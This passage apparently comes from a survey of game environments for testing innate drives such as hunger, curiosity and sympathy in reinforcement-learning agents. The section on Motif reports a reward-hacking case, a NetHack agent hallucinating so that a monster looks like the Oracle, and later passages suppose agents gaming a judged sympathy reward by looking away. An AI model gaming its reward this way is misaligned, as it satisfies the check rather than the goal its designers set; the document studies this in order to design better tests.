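Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents in ForageWorld, a version of Craftax with a 96 by 96 map. Cows appear at fixed places and wander off slowly, so an agent that keeps eating in one patch temporarily depletes it. Predators appear near the food and chase any agent they see. The agent can sleep only when its energy is below half.

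Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the achievement points with a reward based entirely on the body:

r = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(water − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

Each sign is +1 when the level is above 5 and −1 when it is below. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5 per step. The paper describes the reward as positive only when all four levels are above 5, but by this formula an agent still earns 0.3 with one low level and 0.1 with two.

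Unlike the homeostatic formula, this drive rewards the agent for being in a good state rather than for getting closer to one. Staying alive is therefore valuable in itself. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a good state can expect about 50 in discounted future reward, all of which it loses if it dies. But the reward is the same at food levels of 1 and 4, so it doesn't rise as a starving agent begins to recover.

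Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods, much like the agent beside the lake. After about 20,000 rounds, they abruptly began to travel farther, make tools far more often and trade off food against water. The reward curves showed only part of this change, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues borrowed methods from the study of animals.

In a new arena, a trained agent walked in widening loops, as ants and bees do around a displaced nest. It then returned directly to places where it had found food. It ate about once every 95 steps, drank about once every 29 and slept for roughly a quarter of the time.

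Next they asked why an agent returned to one patch instead of another. They fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices, using the moment 50 steps before each meal. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently, where they had seen more cows and eaten less, and avoided patches where they had met predators. Distance to water made no clear difference.

Finally, Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that a simple linear decoder could read the agent's current position from the network's memory, as well as its positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They take this as a sign of planning without an explicit world model. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they had trained the network to predict its own position as a side task, and decoding fell to chance when they removed that task. An agent following a habitual route would also have a predictable future position.

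The same methods could test for hunger. The experimenter could add the agent's food level to the statistical model and check whether hungrier agents accept more dangerous patches. Because Craftax keeps the entire state of the world in a single object, the experimenter could also copy that state at a given moment, lower the agent's food from 8 to 3 and see whether the agent takes a different route.

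### How to compute curiosity

Random network distillation (RND), one of the curiosity drives in Hafner's table, uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its output for everything the agent sees. The copying error is larger for unfamiliar scenes, so it serves as a reward for novelty.

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) instead rewards errors in a learned model of what happens next, and is designed to leave out noise that the agent can't predict. A third method, E3B, rewards the agent for seeing things unlike anything earlier in the same episode. Matthews and colleagues added each method to Craftax's task reward and trained ten agents with each. RND and ICM did not improve the results, and E3B made them significantly worse. The researchers suspect that the achievements already gave the agents enough guidance and that curiosity distracted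 them. However, the E3B agents ate more plants than the others, so the drive did lead them to try different things.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested drives without any task reward in a small grid world with two hazards. Lava kills the agent, and ice makes it slip in a random direction. They compared three drives, which for a state z are

novelty = −ln(visits to z / all visits)

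information gain = expected KL[ model after the outcome ‖ model before it ]

empowerment = the most information that the agent's action can carry about the next state

A square that gets 1 in 100 of the agent's visits has a novelty of 4.6, and one that gets half of them has a novelty of 0.7. Information gain measures how much the agent expects an action to change its predictions.

The agents that sought information gain explored most thoroughly but died often, because they kept stepping onto ice and slipping into lava. They may have kept doing this because moves with random results take longer to learn. One or two tries are enough to learn a move that always has the same result. But if a move has two equally likely results and the agent has seen each once, the expected information gain from another try is about 0.06 nats, using plain counts as the model. After the agent has seen each result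 ten times, the expected gain is still about 0.001 nats. The reward fades, as the theory predicts, but only after the agent has taken many risky steps.

Agents with the empowerment drive never left the starting state and never died. Each agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. Where an agent knows that these three actions lead to different outcomes, its empowerment is ln 3, about 1.1 nats. In an unfamiliar square its empowerment is lower because it doesn't yet know what its actions will do there, so it has little reason to leave.

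When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards together, the agents explored most of the map and avoided ice once they had learned that it was uncontrollable. These agents reached the most new squares per death, though this result comes from only five runs of each kind of agent.

Mantiuk and colleagues then repeated the comparison with DreamerV3, an agent that takes images as input and learns its own representation of them. Combining drives helped less than before. The novelty agent satisfied its drive easily because its internal representation kept changing slightly, so familiar places counted as new. The information-gain agent became fixated on walls that moved at random. In predictable worlds, the empowerment agent settled into what the researchers call a "comfort zone", away from walls and lava, but it roamed when random changes threatened its control.

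Crafter has similar traps. It has lava, and at night the agent's view becomes noisy, like television static. An experimenter could check whether a curious agent stays out in the dark to watch the noise. In the 2021 records, random agents woke safely from sleep in 94 per cent of episodes and RND agents in only 8 per cent, so the drive for novelty may have kept the RND agents awake. If so, curiosity competes directly with the drive for rest, and the experimenter could measure which drive the agent follows as its energy falls.

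### Do other players make Craftax a social test?

*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) introduced two multiplayer versions of Craftax. Craftax-MA puts any number of agents into the ordinary game, with individual or shared rewards. Craftax-Coop has three specialists who depend on each other: only the Forager can collect food and water, only the Miner can make pickaxes, and only the Warrior can make the better swords.

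In Craftax-Coop, an agent that needs something broadcasts a request, which stays open for 10 steps. Any agent that has the item can hand it over from any distance. Agents can also revive a dead teammate, or hurt a living one by accident or on purpose. Each agent can see its teammates' health and current requests.

This setup has most of what a sympathy test needs: a partner whose body runs down, a visible signal of need and a way to help. But by default, all three agents receive every reward, so the Forager has a selfish reason to keep the others alive. To test sympathy, the experimenter would have to give each agent only its own reward, then add a weighted term for the partner's need.

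Whether an agent shares can depend on the exact reward formula. Suppose a gift moves one unit of water from a Forager at 9 to a Miner at 2, the target level is 9, and the Miner's need has a weight of 0.5. If the reward uses the absolute difference from the target, the Forager loses 1 and gains 0.5, so it refuses if only immediate reward counts. With the squared difference, it still loses 1 but gains half of 49 − 36, or 6.5, so it gives. A Forager with the first formula might therefore look unsympathetic when it is simply maximizing its reward.

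Al Omari and colleagues' trained agents learned to trade stone, which the Warrior needs for a sword, but most died of thirst or hunger. The researchers then added a simple bodily drive to the task reward, giving agents +0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and −0.1 for each unit lost, and returns rose noticeably. The original reward already discouraged starving through the loss of health, but that loss came many steps after the agent failed to eat. The drive gave the agent immediate feedback, much as guilt did in Hughes and colleagues' orchard.

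Some features of the game make helping too easy. The Forager can send a gift any distance, so it never has to walk through danger to deliver one. The game also displays teammates' health and requests at all times, so the agent can't avoid seeing them. An experimenter could allow gifts only when the two agents are side by side, and hide the display when they are apart. A test of sympathy should also stay near the surface, because even after 5 billion steps, fewer than 2 per cent of episodes reached the third of the nine levels.

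### A crowd of hungry rivals

Neural MMO imitates online games in which many players share a world. The standard setting has 128 agents on a new map each time. Under the rules in *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), each agent starts with 10 units each of food, water and health, and loses one unit of food and one of water at every step. Health falls when either runs out and recovers when both are above half. Food is scarce, and water is unlimited but available only at a few pools. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) adds that researchers can change all these rates.

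*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) made the reward much easier to customise. The experimenter can read any quantity in the game and write a separate reward for each agent. One agent could therefore have a hunger drive and its neighbour a sympathy drive, in the same world as 126 ordinary agents. In the 2023 contest, agents instead received tasks such as reaching a place or defeating an opponent (*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

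At least one group has already installed a bodily drive. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), an agent earned a reward whenever the lower of its food and water levels rose:

r = increase in min(food, water), or 0 if there is no increase

Using the minimum makes sense, because an agent with plenty of water gains nothing by drinking more. But the formula ignores losses. If supplies fall at a steady rate, an agent that keeps them around 2 has to replace as much as one that keeps them around 9, so over time both receive about the same reward. The reward therefore depends more on eating than on being well fed. The researchers also stopped starvation from killing agents, which rules out avoiding death as an explanation for eating, and made teammates share supplies automatically, so agents never choose whether to help.

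The crowd supplies plenty of strangers, but they are mostly rivals who compete for food, fight, or buy and sell on a global market. If an agent gives up food, the effect may be hard to detect among the actions of more than a hundred others, so a test of sympathy would do better to start with a handful of agents. Suárez and colleagues also report that a broad goal of survival tended to produce a few dominant strategies, and that even the best contestants had not learned to use all of the game's systems.

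### NetHack's hunger, pets and shopkeepers

NetHack is a single-player dungeon game from 1987 that shows its world in text characters. The player descends through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieves the Amulet of Yendor and climbs back out. Death is permanent, so each attempt begins with a new character and a new dungeon. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) connected the game to standard reinforcement-learning software.

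A winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) reports that NetHack episodes are ten to a hundred times as long as those in StarCraft II, a strategy game that researchers often use.

NetHack models hunger in much more detail than Crafter does. A character starts with 900 points of nutrition and normally loses one per turn. It becomes hungry below 150, and later grows weak and faints. A character that keeps eating when overfull can choke to death. Some corpses are poisonous, and food goes bad. A character weak from hunger can often restore its nutrition by praying to its god.

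NetHack's nutrition level gives a homeostatic drive a real set point, since too little and too much food are both dangerous. But the standard interface reports hunger only as a category, such as "hungry" or "weak", and a well-fed character can go 750 turns before the category changes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty that far ahead has almost no weight. The experimenter would have to change the game's code to get the exact nutrition level.

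NetHack also has characters that react to the player. The player usually starts with a small dog or cat, which follows them, fights for them and needs to eat. The pet can starve, which makes it a better partner in this respect than most of Melting Pot's bots. Shopkeepers quote prices, block the door when the player is carrying unpaid goods and attack thieves.

However, these characters follow the same fixed rules in every game. They don't learn from how a particular player treats them, beyond a few simple changes such as a pet becoming less tame. An agent can therefore learn one way to handle every dog. The agent also has selfish reasons to feed a dog, because a live dog kills monsters and can steal goods from shops. The player sees little sign of a pet's hunger until the pet is nearly starving, and has few chances to help a pet that finds its own food.

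*MiniHack the Planet* (2021) presents MiniHack as a way to build small tasks from NetHack's parts, because the full game makes it hard to study one question at a time. For studying a single question, a room with a hungry dog, a hungry player and one piece of food would be far more informative than many complete games.

Agents that learn from scratch have made limited progress on the full game of NetHack. Küttler and colleagues reported that agents using RND for exploration had success in its early stages. BALROG attributes later agents' difficulties to rare rewards, randomness and the long delay between actions and their consequences. Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither rule-based programs nor deep reinforcement learning could complete the game.

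Recent work has turned to language models. *PRO-LONG* (2026) found that an agent built on a coding model did significantly better at NetHack when it had a log of its earlier play. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trained language agents on written descriptions of the game. Its main measure is progress towards winning, because an agent can raise its score without getting much closer to the end. Like the language models in Concordia, these agents are less suited to testing innate drives because they start with motives and knowledge from human text.

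### A drive learned from a language model

A language model can also help define the drive. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues gave a language model pairs of messages from NetHack and asked which one suggested better progress. For example, the model chose a message about finding a staircase over "It's solid stone", but chose neither when comparing "It's solid stone" with an empty message.

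Klissarov and colleagues then trained a reward function to agree with these choices. The usual method gives each message a number, r, so that

probability of preferring a to b = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If a staircase has a value of 2 and solid stone has a value of 0, the probability is 0.88. A separate agent then learns to play using these values as rewards. The language model never plays the game, and the agent doesn't need to understand the messages when it starts. The reward function counts as an innate drive because it is complete before the agent begins to learn, though nobody wrote its values by hand.

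One advantage is that people can inspect the resulting drive, as Klissarov and colleagues did by ranking messages by their reward. But the quality of the drive depends on the model. A smaller model wrongly described NetHack as a first-person shooter when asked about the game.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a surprising failure in one task that inspecting the drive did not rule out. The agent had to reach the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. In NetHack, eating or drinking certain things can make a character hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. The task's code checked only whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. When Klissarov and colleagues combined the learned drive with the task reward, the agent learned to hallucinate until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which earned it the reward without reaching the real one.

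This case shows unusually clearly how a drive's trigger, here a symbol on the screen, can differ from its intended object, a meeting with the Oracle. It also shows why an experimenter should test the drive and the task reward together as well as separately, since the agent may use behaviour encouraged by one to exploit the other.

This particular weakness would affect a sympathy drive that recognises a pet by its symbol, because the agent could hallucinate a healthy dog, but it would not affect a hunger drive that reads the character's true nutrition.

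### The games against the six requirements

The table below compares the games on the requirements from earlier. For speed, it gives the time needed for 400 runs of 10 million steps. The figures for Crafter, Craftax and NetHack come from Matthews and colleagues' tests on one machine and include learning time. The Craftax-Coop figure comes from Al Omari and colleagues' training runs on a different graphics processor. The Neural MMO figure is for one processor core with agents acting at random, so training would take longer.

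| Requirement | Crafter | Craftax | Craftax-Coop | Neural MMO | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom reward | Easy | Easy | Easy, once rewards are separate | Built in for each agent | Easy, but exact hunger needs new code |
| Partners with needs | None | None | Two teammates | 127 others, mostly rivals | A scripted pet |
| Episode length | Up to 10,000 steps | Up to 100,000 | Tens of thousands in a good game | Adjustable | Hundreds of thousands in a winning game |
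| Rich state | Moderate | Good | Good | Good | Excellent |
| Observing and intervening | Can read levels and map | Can copy and edit the whole state | Can copy and edit the whole state | Can read the whole state | Difficult in the full game, easier in MiniHack |
| Time for 400 runs | 29 days | 4 hours | 14 hours | 15 days | 8 days |

Ten million steps are probably enough to study drinking and eating, but not much else in the harder games. At a billion steps per run, 400 runs would take about 17 days in Craftax and more than two years in NetHack. Craftax-Classic runs faster than Craftax and has the same bodily levels as Crafter, so it makes sense to try a hunger drive there before moving to a larger map.

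Testing a drive that depends on what the agent is thinking also requires companions that go on living out of sight. Crafter removes creatures when the player moves far away and creates new ones nearby. If an experimenter added a hungry companion under the same rule, the agent could end its hunger by walking far enough away that the game removed the companion.

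## What do three-dimensional worlds such as Minecraft and XLand add?

Three-dimensional worlds show the agent its surroundings from its own point of view. In Crafter or Melting Pot, the agent sees a patch of ground from above and usually has to walk away from a hungry partner to lose sight of it, whereas in Minecraft it can look away with one mouse movement. Walls and darkness also hide things, and a partner looks different from the front, from behind and from fifty blocks away. The same difficulties would arise outside a simulator for any drive that depends on recognising a partner through the agent's own senses. However, experiments in three-dimensional worlds run more slowly, and agents need much more experience to learn.

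### Hunger and company in Minecraft

Minecraft is a commercial game in which the player digs up and places metre-wide blocks in a practically endless, randomly generated landscape. It has about 30 kinds of creature and over 350 recipes for making things (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*).

The player in Minecraft has a health bar and a hunger bar. In Crafter food runs down with time, but in Minecraft it runs down when the player sprints, jumps, fights or digs, and a healthy player who stands still doesn't get hungry at all. An agent with a homeostatic hunger drive could therefore keep its drive satisfied by standing in a hole for the whole episode. The experimenter can prevent this by using a game command to apply a status effect that drains food steadily. The experimenter can also set the difficulty to normal, where starvation takes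 the player down to half a heart but doesn't kill it, which weakens the incentive to eat just to stay alive.

A tame wolf is the closest thing Minecraft has to a ready-made partner. Its tail droops as its health falls, so the agent can see when it is hurt and heal it by feeding it meat. But the wolf never gets hungry on its own, and because it fights for its owner, the agent has a selfish reason to look after it.

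A second player makes a better partner because it has its own hunger bar and the agent can drop food for it. Other players can't see that bar, but a very hungry player can't sprint. The experimenter could pass the bar's value to the reward function as privileged state, or make the agent infer hunger from the player's slow movement.

Like Crafter, Minecraft simulates only the areas near players. If the agent moves far enough away from a wolf, the wolf stays unchanged until the agent returns. Adding a second player avoids this problem, because the game also simulates the area around that player.

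### Ways to connect an agent to Minecraft

Researchers have built several interfaces to Minecraft. Microsoft released Malmo, a free research version, in 2016. MineRL grew out of competitions from 2019 to 2021 and comes with recordings of human play. MineDojo, a collection of tasks with written instructions, runs on top of Malmo.

*MineStudio* (2024) describes a more recent package that suits drive experiments well. Experimenters can write callbacks, small pieces of code that the simulator runs during the game, to compute complex rewards, issue game commands, change the terrain or log the episode. By contrast, the Minecraft Gym in *Safactory* (2026) gives a positive reward only when the agent completes its task, and the agent has to rely on first-person vision. The Gym comes as a ready-made software image because the game engine and its graphics are awkward to install on a server.

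All of these run the real game, which is slow and needs a lot of computing power. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes MBAG, a simplified imitation of Minecraft in Python and C that runs about 100 times as fast. MBAG can also connect to Malmo, so researchers can watch a trained agent in the real game or let a person play alongside it.

| Interface | Speed | Custom reward | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
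| Malmo | Slow | Yes, with some programming | Yes |
| MineRL | Slow | Yes, through a wrapper | Standard tasks have one player |
| MineDojo | Slow | Yes, and its tasks can check the true state | Standard tasks have one player |
| MineStudio | Real game with faster rendering | Easy, through callbacks | One player per world as standard |
| MBAG | About 100 times the real game | Easy | Yes |

MBAG is an environment for training assistants. The assistant and a person share one reward for finishing a building, but only the person knows what the building should look like. The assistant has to work this out, much as an agent with a sympathy drive has to work out what its partner needs. In one version, players collect blocks and can give them to each other; in the other, which the experiments used, everyone has unlimited blocks. The first version would suit a test of sympathy better, because giving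 away a block leaves the agent with fewer. The experimenter would also have to add hunger, because MBAG's players only build.

### The price of a diamond

The main test of progress in Minecraft has been to obtain a diamond after starting with nothing. The player has to chop wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe, smelt iron for an even better one, and finally dig deep underground. An experienced person takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at the game's 20 steps per second.

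DreamerV3 was the first program to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a graded series of lessons. Hafner and colleagues trained it for 100 million steps, which took 8.9 days on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. *Nature* published their revised account, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in 2025. All ten training runs found at least one diamond, but even at the end of training only 0.4 per cent of episodes produced one. The standard methods PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA never found any.

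In each episode the agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond. It lost 0.01 points for each heart of health lost and gained 0.01 for each one restored. The researchers also simplified the controls, so that crafting took a single action and the agent didn't have to hold a key down for a long time to break a block.

The discount factor helps explain why the 12 points matter. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. If the 12 items were spread evenly over 24,000 steps, they would be 2,000 steps apart, and a reward 2,000 steps away keeps only 0.2 per cent of its weight. At the start of the episode, the reward for the diamond, 24,000 steps away, would keep less than one part in 10³¹. The agent therefore chops its first tree for the point that comes with the log rather than for the diamond,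 and the later points lead it most of the way to the diamond.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe an agent, Dreamer 4, that had to learn from recordings alone, without any practice in the game. Paid players made the recordings, which total 2,541 hours, or about 183 million frames. Dreamer 4 first learns a world model that predicts the video, then learns to copy the players' actions, and finally improves by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions.

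The agent also had plenty of guidance. The recordings came with logs of game events, which the researchers used to define 20 sub-tasks, such as mining iron ore, each with its own reward. During the test, they prompted the agent with a fixed sequence of sub-tasks leading to the diamond.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in the game | 100 million steps | None |
| Human recordings | None | 2,541 hours |
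| Intermediate rewards | 12 items | 20 sub-tasks |
| Hardware | One A100 for 8.9 days | 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips |
| Controls | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Longest episode | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, since the controls and time limits differ. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed to mine a diamond, in 29 per cent of episodes. Gemma 3, a model that had learned from far more images and text, did so in 11 per cent after training on the same recordings.

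### What would an agent with only innate drives do?

Without the 12 points, an agent with only a hunger drive has no reason to look for diamonds. The first cow or pig it eats satisfies its hunger, and digging uses up food, so the drive slightly discourages going underground. An agent that stays in a meadow all its life may have an excellent hunger drive but would score near zero on the diamond task.

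Farming would let an agent satisfy its hunger, but it has the same problem as the berry bush described earlier. If a crop ripens 20 minutes after planting, the agent needs a γ of about 0.99996 per step for the harvest to keep 37 per cent of its weight. The experimenter should either shorten the growing time or choose a different test.

Minecraft gives a curiosity drive more to discover. MineRL's list of 12 items works like a curiosity drive directed toward the diamond, since the agent earns points for each item only once per episode. An experimenter could remove that direction by giving 1 point for the first of any item. DreamerV3's version of the game tracks over 400 items, so the agent could earn plenty of points without going near iron. The experimenter could then see how far the drive takes the agent when the rewards don't mark the route to the diamond.

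Rare outcomes also make it hard to measure a drive's effect. If a drive raised the share of episodes with a diamond from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, the experimenter would need nearly 6,000 test episodes with the drive and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Each episode can last up to 36,000 steps, so testing could take more steps than training did. This estimate accounts for chance variation between episodes but not for differences between training runs.

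Starting the agent close to the choice being tested makes more sense. Each episode could begin with the agent holding bread and standing near a hungry player, with a wall between them. The agent would still have to learn to see and move, but it wouldn't have to discover how to bake bread first.

In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues keep the world model fixed while the agent practises inside it, and train only two small networks, one for actions and one for values. An experimenter could also save effort this way, by training one large world model and then testing hunger, curiosity and sympathy inside it with fairly little extra computation. The model has no hunger variable, but a small network could learn to read the hunger bar from the images the model generates.

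Dreamer 4 complicates this plan because it starts by imitating people, and a penalty then keeps its behaviour close to what it copied. People eat when their hunger bar runs low, so an agent that copied them would too, whether or not it had a hunger drive. Removing the imitation would make the effect of a drive easier to isolate, but the agent would then have to start learning from random actions, and its world model may predict badly when the agent does things that no player did.

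The model also predicts each frame from only the previous 9.6 seconds, and even within that time the items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves. If a hungry partner stays out of view for ten seconds, the model has no record that the partner was hungry.

### How XLand makes its tasks

XLand offers a very large number of short tasks instead of one long one. DeepMind introduced it in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A program generates each world, a landscape of platforms and ramps with simple objects such as balls, cubes and pyramids. It then gives every player a goal built from relations between things, such as holding the yellow ball, or standing near the black pyramid while staying out of another player's sight. At each step the agent earns a reward of 1 if its goal is met and 0 if it isn't. The other players are also trained agents, and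 the players' goals may align, conflict or do some of both.

The training program chooses tasks to match the agent's ability. It generates a candidate task, lets the agent try it, and keeps it if the agent does neither too well nor too badly and a simple control policy does poorly. DeepMind trained populations of agents one after another, and each new population began by learning to imitate the best agent from the previous one. The final agents failed completely on only a small share of the held-out tasks.

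*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a later version of XLand. This version adds rules that transform objects, so a ball and a pyramid might turn into a cube when they touch. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at the same task and remembers earlier ones, which lets it explore in the first and use what it found in the rest. AdA's curriculum mostly replays tasks on which the agent seems to have the most room to improve.

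DeepMind compared AdA with people on 30 held-out, hand-written tasks. Both improved with more trials. AdA improved on over 80 per cent of the tasks, and on most tasks it improved at least as steeply as people did. An agent like this would be interesting to test with an innate drive, because it can quickly learn how an unfamiliar world works. If it then failed to meet its partner's needs, poor exploration would be an unlikely explanation.

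### A goal for an episode and a drive for life

XLand's goals look a bit like drives, since a piece of code computes reward from the state of the world. The difference is that the code changes in every episode:

XLand goal: r(t) = g(s(t)), with a new g in each episode

innate drive: r(t) = d(s(t)), with the same d for life

An XLand agent receives the goal g as an input along with the picture. It may have to hold the yellow ball in one episode and avoid it in the next, so it learns to read the goal and act on it. A lasting attachment to yellow balls would lose it reward. If yellow balls restored its energy in every episode, it would benefit from valuing them and the places where they turn up. Byrnes's account of human motives depends on a few fixed drives gradually giving value in this way to everything a person learns.

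An XLand agent that helps its partner when its goal requires it is following an instruction, so we can't infer what it would do with a different goal or with none. To install a drive, the experimenter would have to use the same reward code in every episode and stop showing it to the agent as a goal. A hunger drive would also need a body, which XLand's players don't have.

XLand's changing goals could still be very useful on the partner's side. Suppose the agent's reward is

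U = g(self) + w·g(partner)

with w = 0.5. If the agent holds a ball that only the partner needs, handing it over earns the agent 0.5 per step. If both need it, handing it over turns 1 per step into 0.5, so the agent should keep it. Because the partner wants something different in each episode, the agent can't succeed by handing over balls out of habit. As long as the partner's goal stays hidden, the agent has to work out from the partner's behaviour what would help. A partner that is always short of the same food can't test this.

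### How a curriculum can hide a drive's effect

A curriculum that selects tasks by the agent's results can hide the effect of a drive when researchers compare agents with and without it. Suppose the curriculum keeps only tasks that the agent completes between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Early in training, agents with a hunger drive complete food-finding tasks 85 per cent of the time, and agents without it 60 per cent. The curriculum drops these tasks for the agents with the drive, while the others keep practising them. By the end of training, both groups may find food equally well, and the drive will seem to have had no effect.

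The opposite can happen too. If agents with a sympathy drive are slightly worse at sharing tasks at first, perhaps succeeding 15 per cent of the time against 25 per cent for agents without it, the curriculum discards those tasks before the drive has had time to help. Success rates during training are little help in either case, because the curriculum makes tasks harder as agents improve, which keeps both groups' rates near the middle of the range.

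To fix this, the experimenter can record the tasks that one agent trained on and give the same list, in the same order, to the agent it is compared with. Psychologists do something similar with "yoked" animals, where one animal's choices determine what happens to both. The experimenter should also test all the agents on a fixed set of tasks that the curriculum never includes.

XLand's generations need similar care, because a new agent that imitates the best old one can inherit habits of helping that the old one learned under a different reward function. If the experimenter switches off sympathy in the fifth generation and the agent still helps, the habit may come from the fourth. To rule this out, each agent in the comparison should start from scratch.

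### What can outsiders use?

DeepMind kept XLand in-house, so most researchers need a substitute. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds its main ideas on a flat grid in JAX. It is open source, keeps the changing rules and goals, and comes with millions of ready-made tasks. It can reach millions of steps per second during training. At one million steps per second, the 400 runs of 10 million steps that the previous section used for comparison would take a little over an hour.

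The smaller version of XLand leaves out the first-person view and the physics, so the agent doesn't need to recognise an object from an odd angle or judge whether a ramp will hold it. Its standard tasks also have only one agent, which is a more serious loss for testing social drives. Neither version includes hunger, though adding an energy counter and food to a grid world takes little work.

XLand-MiniGrid is best suited to testing curiosity. An agent can meet new rules in every episode, whereas in Crafter only the maps are new once it has learned the rules. An experimenter could add a square that changes colour at random and check whether the agent watches it or goes to find out what happens when a ball touches a pyramid.

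*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) offers a Minecraft-like JAX world that extends Craftax. It is designed for studying how several self-interested agents, each pursuing its own goals, learn from one another. Such learning is worth controlling for in any social test, because a beginner that stays close to an expert may look fond of it when it has only learned that following the expert leads to food.

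### Worlds drawn by a neural network

Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, uses a neural network instead of a game engine to draw the world frame by frame from a written description and the player's actions. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that it runs at 24 frames per second and stays largely consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. A tree that leaves the view is usually still there when the player looks back. The user can also type in events as the world runs, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character.

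In January 2026, Google opened an experimental version to some of its paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). According to TechSpot, a Google talk at a game developers' conference put the current model's consistency at around a minute and the first release's at only a few seconds. These figures are hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, unless the talk and the announcement used different standards of consistency. Either way, an experimenter should plan for about a minute of consistency.

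A minute, or 1,440 frames, is long enough to see whether an agent feeds a partner standing in front of it, but too short to see whether the agent leaves a winter store alone. It is also far too short for the lasting relationships that a drive for approval would need.

Having several agents is an even bigger problem. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list accurate interaction between independent agents in a shared world as an open research challenge, and say the range of actions is limited. Hafner and colleagues, comparing world models for Dreamer 4, describe Genie 3's controls as camera movements and one general "interact" button. An agent with these controls might be able to approach a hungry villager, but the experimenter couldn't count on it having a separate action for giving the villager bread.

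The hardest problem with Genie 3 is that it has no stored value for a state such as hunger. Minecraft keeps a player's hunger as a number in memory, whereas Genie 3 only generates a picture of, say, a villager who looks hungry. The reward therefore can't be calculated from a true hunger level, and the experimenter can't check the agent's behaviour against one. When the villager leaves the view, no stored energy level keeps falling, so the villager may look fed on returning because that was the more plausible image for the network to generate.

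One workaround would be to keep the bodies in ordinary code. A short program could track each villager's energy and use typed events to prompt Genie 3 to draw, for example, a thin villager holding its stomach. The drive could then use the true number while the agent saw only the picture. It is unclear whether Genie 3 would draw the same villager reliably enough, and it would still be slow, since 4 billion steps in one copy take more than five years at 24 frames per second.

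### Judging the screen instead of reading the state

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that can act in three-dimensional worlds. The team built it on Gemini, Google's large language model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing commercial games. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It completed about twice as many tasks as the previous version and came close to human performance in the games it had trained on. The team also tested it in unfamiliar games, including Minecraft, and in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3.

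Commercial games don't usually give researchers access to their internal state. To check whether SIMA 2 had succeeded, the SIMA Team used software that reads the text on the screen, or asked five people to watch each video. Only the research environments, such as MineDojo, supplied the true state. An experimenter who wanted to give an agent hunger in a commercial game would also have to read the game's state from the screen.

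In some of its tests, SIMA 2 learned new skills without human help. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched and scored the agent's attempts. The scoring model can supply a reward even when the experimenter can't read the world's state directly. For example, it could rate how hungry a villager looks, and the experimenter could use that rating in a sympathy drive.

That would bring back the weaknesses of a drive that depends on recognition. The agent could improve its score by turning away from a hungry villager or by finding an angle from which the villager looks well, much as the NetHack agent got credit for finding the Oracle by hallucinating.

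SIMA 2 itself is a poor subject for testing an innate drive, as are the language models in Concordia and NetHack and the language-model agents that now play Minecraft in societies.

### Rich pictures and rich bodies

A world can be beautiful and still contain little that matters to a drive. Genie 3 can draw a far more convincing face than Melting Pot, whose whole image is 88 pixels wide. But the child in Melting Pot's Daycare has a timer that determines when it will have a tantrum, and Genie 3's face has no comparable mechanism behind it. An experimenter can judge a visual detail by whether it reveals or hides anybody's condition. Unlike a sunset, a wolf's drooping tail matters by this test, and so does a wall that blocks the view of it.

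The agent must also be able to perceive the world's detail. DreamerV3 receives Minecraft as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. At the game's normal field of view, a wolf's tail ten blocks away is about two pixels long, so the agent may be unable to tell a healthy wolf from a dying one at that distance. A larger image would help, but it would make training even slower.

The table below applies the six requirements. The Minecraft time is based on DreamerV3's speed on one graphics processor. DreamerV3 does a lot of learning per step, so a simpler agent could be faster.

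| Requirement | Minecraft | XLand | XLand-MiniGrid | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom reward | Easy with callbacks | In-house only | Easy, but hunger needs new code | Only by judging the picture |
| Partners with needs | A second player with its own hunger | Players with goals but no bodies | None as standard | Unreliable |
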